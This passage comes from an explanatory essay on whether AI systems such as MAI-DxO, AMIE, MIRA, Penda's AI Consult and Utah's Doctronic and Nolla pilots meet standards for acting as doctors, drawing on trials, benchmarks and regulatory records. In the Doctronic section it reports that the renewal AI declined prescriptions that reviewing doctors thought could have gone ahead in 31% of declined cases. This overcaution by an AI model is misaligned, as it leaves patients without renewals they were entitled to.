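MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth with past gastric bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit. The surgery can reduce what the body absorbs, and such a diet may contain little vitamin C. The body needs vitamin C to make collagen, a protein that holds gums and blood vessels together. Scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C, would therefore explain the bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth, which a nerve disorder would not. MAI-DxO ordered a blood test for vitamin C, which confirmed scurvy.

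MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 83% of all 304 cases. Generalist doctors were correct about 22% of the time from memory and about 36% when they could look things up. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, so the panel added only about four points, but it cut the estimated cost of diagnosis from $8,409 to $5,430 per case. A version with a budget scored 80.9% at $2,241 per case, less than half of what the doctors with reference material spent.

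Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases as on the older ones, and the journal published most of those 56 after the models' training data ended.

The doctors' scores are a poor measure of how good they are at their jobs. The journal picks these cases because they are hard and instructive, and a family doctor would refer many of them to a specialist. In the 2025 version, the 21 doctors worked alone, 17 of them were in primary care, and the best solved only 41%. Nori, Daswani and colleagues concede that nobody could expect one doctor to master such a range of cases, and they ask whether the fair comparison is with a whole hospital team.

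The cases also differ from ordinary practice because none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. The test therefore cannot measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. The *Science* paper partly addresses the complaint about hard cases with a second set, from 325 emergency patients, on which MAI-DxO scored about 80% and the doctors about 47%. The AMIE interviews included ten patients with no worrying new diagnosis. AMIE seemed to keep its lead on them, but ten cases are too few to be sure.

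### Consulting other doctors

MAI-DxO's panel only partly resembles a consultation between doctors. The Dr. Challenger role can point out that bleeding gums do not fit a nerve disorder, and a large part of a colleague's value is this kind of second look. But all five roles use the same model, so a fact about scurvy that is missing from the model is unavailable to the whole panel. The panel also meets on every case, so MAI-DxO never has to determine whether a second opinion is needed.

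Nori, Daswani and colleagues argue that the leading models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. Such a model may have less need of colleagues' knowledge, but doctors also consult each other for other reasons. A surgeon has to agree to operate, and the doctor who saw the patient last year may remember something that is missing from the notes.

There is little evidence about real exchanges with colleagues. AMIE was about as good as the doctors at recommending escalation, and Liévin and colleagues say AMIE successfully used information from other consultants. But neither study had AMIE discuss a patient with a colleague who disagreed.

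Combining two opinions well is difficult. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from having better advice available. An AI might be just as bad at using a doctor's advice.

### Hospital records

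Actors' scripts and published cases are tidier than a hospital's files. In 2024, Hager and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that the LLMs of the time did worse than doctors at diagnosing from hospital records. Two studies from 2026 had the opposite result.

Ferber and colleagues tested an AI agent called MIRA, which works in a sealed-off electronic record system. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it has eleven tools with more than 85,000 options. It can question the patient, order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs, plan surgery and admit the patient to hospital. The researchers used 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of real hospital records, and a second AI played the patient using only what was in the record. On 311 of the cases, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for ten doctors. MIRA also requested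 53.5% of the relevant procedures, while the doctors requested 38.3%.

The cases covered only eight diagnoses. The doctors came from internal medicine, radiology and blood and cancer medicine, so some may have been out of practice with emergencies. The simulated patient's answers came from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the hospital stay. A real patient might begin by mentioning an unrelated sore knee, which a summary written with hindsight would probably leave out. The cardiologist Eric Topol writes in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that MIRA and the new AMIE go well beyond earlier systems, but he considers the findings preliminary because real medicine is so different from the test conditions.

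*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *Science* published the study in April 2026 without the word "superhuman" in the title. One of its six experiments used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The researchers graded the diagnoses at three points between triage, the first quick assessment, and admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

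At triage, the model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of patients (51), compared with 55.3% (42) for the doctors. The difference is small enough that chance could explain much of it. The gap was far larger in a separate experiment on planning care from written cases, where the model scored 89% and the doctors 34%.

The model worked only from written records, so someone had already interviewed the patient and chosen what to record. This matters least at triage, when the record is still short, and the model was ahead there too. But the study tests how well a model interprets other people's interviews. AMIE conducted its own interviews, though the patients were played by actors.

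Another study from April 2026 was less favourable. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 general LLMs, including GPT-5, on 29 standard cases presented in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but that the models were poor at listing the possible diagnoses. This early list matters because it determines which tests a doctor orders next. According to Science Media Centre Spain, the researchers concluded that nobody should rely on the models without a professional's supervision. The result is compatible with AMIE's, since a system can fall short of a medical textbook and still do better than a family doctor.

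### Physical examination

None of these systems examined a patient. In the MAI-DxO test, the Gatekeeper describes examination findings in words, so a player must know when to ask about an enlarged spleen but does not have to detect one by touch.

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab et al., 2025) tested another version of AMIE, which could interpret images. Patient-actors uploaded skin photographs, heart tracings and laboratory results during the chat. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the right one in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for 19 primary care doctors. Uploads can show what a camera or a machine records, but not findings that require touch, such as a tender abdomen. A nurse could supply those findings without breaking Etzioni's conditions, provided the AI knows what to ask the nurse to check.

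### How far the systems meet the consultation standard

AI has at least matched primary care doctors at interviewing, diagnosing and planning care under test conditions. These results come from several systems, whereas Etzioni described a single doctor. One current model could probably do all of these tasks about as well, because the systems rest on general LLMs with extra training or instructions, and GPT-5 alone came close to MAI-DxO. However, these studies did not test any single model on all of the tasks.

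The tests less clearly cover "a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances". Brodeur and colleagues tested only internal and emergency medicine. In its first study, AMIE matched or beat the doctors in every specialty except the combined group of obstetrics, gynaecology and urology. No study tested a real discussion with another doctor, and the designers of every case knew its answer beforehand.

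If any unfamiliar case counts as an unanticipated circumstance, it is reasonable to say that AI had met most of the consultation standard by 2026, with consulting colleagues as the main gap. On a stricter reading, the AI would also have to cope when a patient's daughter takes over the conversation and contradicts him, or when the hospital has lost the blood sample. These studies did not test such situations.

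## Real patients: clinical validity and practice without a doctor

A test of medical skill has clinical validity if good results on it predict safe and effective care of real patients. This requires more than construct validity, because a test can measure diagnostic skill accurately and still predict poorly whether patients get better. Suppose a woman with chest pain types "bad heartburn, what can I take?" into a chatbot. The chatbot may have excellent knowledge of heart attacks, but she has not mentioned the ache in her left arm. If it asks about other symptoms and she tells it about the ache, it may list a heart attack among four possible causes, and she may settle on the mildest. Or she may understand the danger and stay at home anyway because nobody else can look after her son.

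A written case removes all of these problems, because it already mentions the arm pain and the test ends once the model gives the right answer. The AMIE studies restored part of the difficulty by having AMIE question actors, but the actors never had to decide whether to follow its advice.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much goes wrong between a model's knowledge and the user's decision. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command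 R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. People without an LLM did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high. People with an LLM chose the right level of care in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as people without one. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, so even with perfect communication, many people would have chosen the wrong level of care.

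Much of the loss happened after the model had given a correct answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of all suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

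The rest of the loss came earlier in the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that in 16 the first message left out information the model needed. The person supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

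Neither MedQA questions nor simulated patients predicted these results well. In several cases a model scored above 80% on MedQA questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When an LLM took the place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did poorly on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason for caution about MIRA, the hospital agent whose "patients" were played by a second AI. It matters less for AMIE, whose main tests used human actors.

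There are good objections to applying the study to the AI of late 2026. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models was a reasoning model. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical tests and call their result a lower bound, though they doubt that the gains would necessarily reach users. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to role-play. A real patient knows far more about the symptoms than a paragraph can convey and has a stronger reason to read the answer carefully, but may also be frightened or confused.

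Another objection is that nobody had set up these models to act as doctors. The user led the conversation, whereas a doctor asks the questions and then says clearly what to do. Google trained AMIE to interview patients, and a system like that might get most of the information that Bean's participants left out. Bean's study also had no group that talked to a doctor, so it cannot show how many participants would have misunderstood one. The study is strong evidence that an ordinary 2024 chatbot did not give the public the benefit of its medical knowledge, but much weaker evidence about a current system designed to lead a consultation.

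### Clinics in Nairobi

A study in Kenya involved real patients but left the decisions to clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. A green mark means it found no problem, a yellow mark offers advice the clinician can ignore, and a red mark opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave their decision unchanged.

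In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Clinicians with and without the tool saw almost 40,000 patients in total during the study. The tool checked the work of clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya and have three years of academic training and a year's internship. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

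During the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's red warnings left nearly as many of the flagged problems uncorrected as clinicians who could not. Some wrote up their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. The software had also slowed down because so many clinicians were using it at once. Penda fixed the delay, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. These obstacles had nothing to do with GPT-4o's medical knowledge, so no exam would have revealed them.

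The effect on patients' recovery is less certain. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever care they receive, so a real benefit would be hard to detect this way. The reduction in errors was measured from written records, and the tool may have improved the records more than the care by prompting clinicians to write down more. The largest fall, 32%, was in history-taking errors, which fits that explanation.

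The panel's doctors also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the panel. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

AI Consult was not ready to work alone. In visits where its final rating of the treatment was green, the panel still found a treatment error about a third of the time. Its warnings about laboratory tests and scans had no clear relation to the panel's judgement. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and Penda had picked it partly for speed, so a newer one might do much better. The study supports the claim that an LLM can make clinicians better at their work, which is different from being Etzioni's AI doctor.

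### Whether the doctor adds anything

Results on whether AI assistance helps doctors are mixed. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 hardly helped doctors with written cases, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than they did. Bean and colleagues cite a similar finding for chest X-rays, where radiologists with AI help did no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. If doctors mostly overrule an AI's good advice, the two together will do worse than the AI alone.

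In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others extended this reasoning in the medical journal *JAMA*. They expect autonomous AI to surpass doctors who work with AI. Khosla's firm was an early investor in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in the prediction, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not refute it.

The weak point of the experiments with written cases and X-rays is that they leave out the work of questioning the patient or deciding that an X-ray is needed, so their scores for the AI alone don't measure how it would perform without a doctor. Bean's study shows what can happen when no professional does that work. At Penda, clinicians ignored the warnings for a month but acted on many of them after coaching, which is evidence that people can learn to use good advice.

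A defender of autonomous AI could reply that AMIE gathers the facts itself, and did so about as well as primary care doctors. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether that result holds for real patients, who have not learned a script and may have several problems at once. If it does, the argument for keeping a doctor in every consultation is much weaker, at least for care that needs no physical contact. But if AI interviews of real patients go more like the conversations in Bean's study, a high score on a finished case means much less than it seems to.

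### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than these studies by planning to let AI make some decisions without a doctor checking them first. Its Office of AI Policy can waive a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement* with the company Doctronic, signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets an AI system renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers.

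A patient first proves his identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what side effects he has noticed, what else he takes and whether he has had the blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit the guidelines, the system approves the renewal. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it must pass the case to a doctor.

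The agreement required a doctor to approve each renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, review each one afterwards for the next 1,000, and then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The state later tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the next step, and the office must approve the move.

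Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. The AI was more likely to be too careful than too lax. Doctors thought 31% of the renewals it declined could have gone ahead.

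These are good results for a narrow task. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. However, the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a fall or a new herbal remedy, the doctor reading its notes would probably not know about it either. The review therefore tested the AI's judgement much more than the quality of its questions.

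About three months after the launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A doctor was still approving every renewal then, and also when Fierce Healthcare wrote about the pilot some months later.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the program only after it was running. They also argued that each renewal needs a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and so is not routine paperwork. A patient who keeps renewing without such a decision may spend months or years on the wrong treatment. For example, the Doctronic list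 includes apixaban, a blood thinner whose proper dose can change as a patient ages and the kidneys weaken.

Doctronic had already argued in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so a system that asks a full set of questions every time may be more careful than the practice it replaces. The comparison is fair, and the board's letter describes how doctors should handle renewals more than how busy doctors always do. But a doctor who renews without a conversation may have treated the patient for ten years, while the AI has only the answers to its questions and the prescription records.

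The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and invited the board to help assess the data. This safeguard was a good reason not to stop the program that week, but it did not answer the objection to the later phases, when the AI would renew prescriptions first and a doctor would see some of them afterwards or not at all. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

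In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, takes a position somewhere between them. She thinks the pilot deserves analysis rather than dismissal, given the shortage of doctors in rural areas, but noted how little anyone knew about the system's performance.

### First prescriptions for acne

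In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and let an AI system from Nolla Health diagnose acne and prescribe for it. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Press reports described the doctor's role differently. Sunil (2026) put the absence of a doctor in the headline, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) described doctors at every stage.

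According to the state, doctors' involvement decreases as the pilot advances. At first, two doctors must independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards. Finally, doctors review only a sample of cases. The table compares this pilot with the renewal program and uses the company's figures for the number of acne patients.

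| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | One doctor approves each in advance, for 250 prescriptions per medication group | Two doctors approve each in advance, for the first 100 patients |
| Stage 2 | A doctor reviews each afterwards | A doctor reviews each afterwards, at least weekly, for up to 500 patients |
| Stage 3 | A doctor reviews 5–10% a month | A doctor reviews 10% a month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

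To leave the first stage, Nolla's system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time, and the company says the stage will last at least four weeks. So "without a doctor" was wrong for the first patients, but it fairly describes how most prescriptions would go out in the third stage.

Treating acne goes further than renewing prescriptions, because no doctor has already made the diagnosis or chosen the drug, but it is still a tiny part of medicine. The system may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it must turn away patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Two other pilots the state approved around the same time widen the range slightly. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that all three pilots could eventually provide care plans or medication without human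 review.

### Permission and ability

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The same software would therefore be allowed to handle prescriptions in Utah but not in a state without such a waiver, although its abilities would be identical in both.

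A regulator can also let software prescribe before anyone has shown that it is able to. The Utah Office of AI Policy describes its agreements mainly as a way to gather evidence, and states that they are not an endorsement of the product. The wording of a prescription doesn't reliably show who made the decision, because every prescription is issued under a licensed doctor's name, including those that no doctor will have read. A human is still legally the prescriber of those, even though the software would be making the decision.

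One long-term idea on the state's slides is an AI licence modelled on a doctor's, with a "digital residency" under state supervision. That would produce much better evidence than the present pilots, provided the residency resembled a human one, in which a resident on a hospital ward sees whatever patients come in.

### The practice standard

Penda's clinics come closest to the range of work that the practice standard requires. Korom and colleagues describe clinicians there who treat every age group and organ system, often on the same day, but the AI only checked their decisions. In Utah, AI might eventually make decisions itself, but only for prescription renewals and a few simple conditions.

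Utah's pilots could succeed fully without meeting the standard, because their safety rules exclude the cases most important to it. The state has excluded emergencies and unstable patients, and the AI has to stop and call a person when anything unexpected happens. These rules are sensible, and knowing when to hand over a case is part of what Etzioni asked for when he said that an AI doctor should consult others. But a doctor who hands over a difficult case usually has to keep the patient safe in the meantime, and someone else has to be able to take the case.

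On the evidence from Nairobi, Utah and Bean's experiment, AI has not met the practice standard. It has helped clinicians across a wide range of primary care and has begun to take over a few of the most predictable decisions doctors make. Results in simulated consultations make it a serious possibility that current models could do far more than regulators allow. If they can, caution about patients' safety would keep that hidden for some time.
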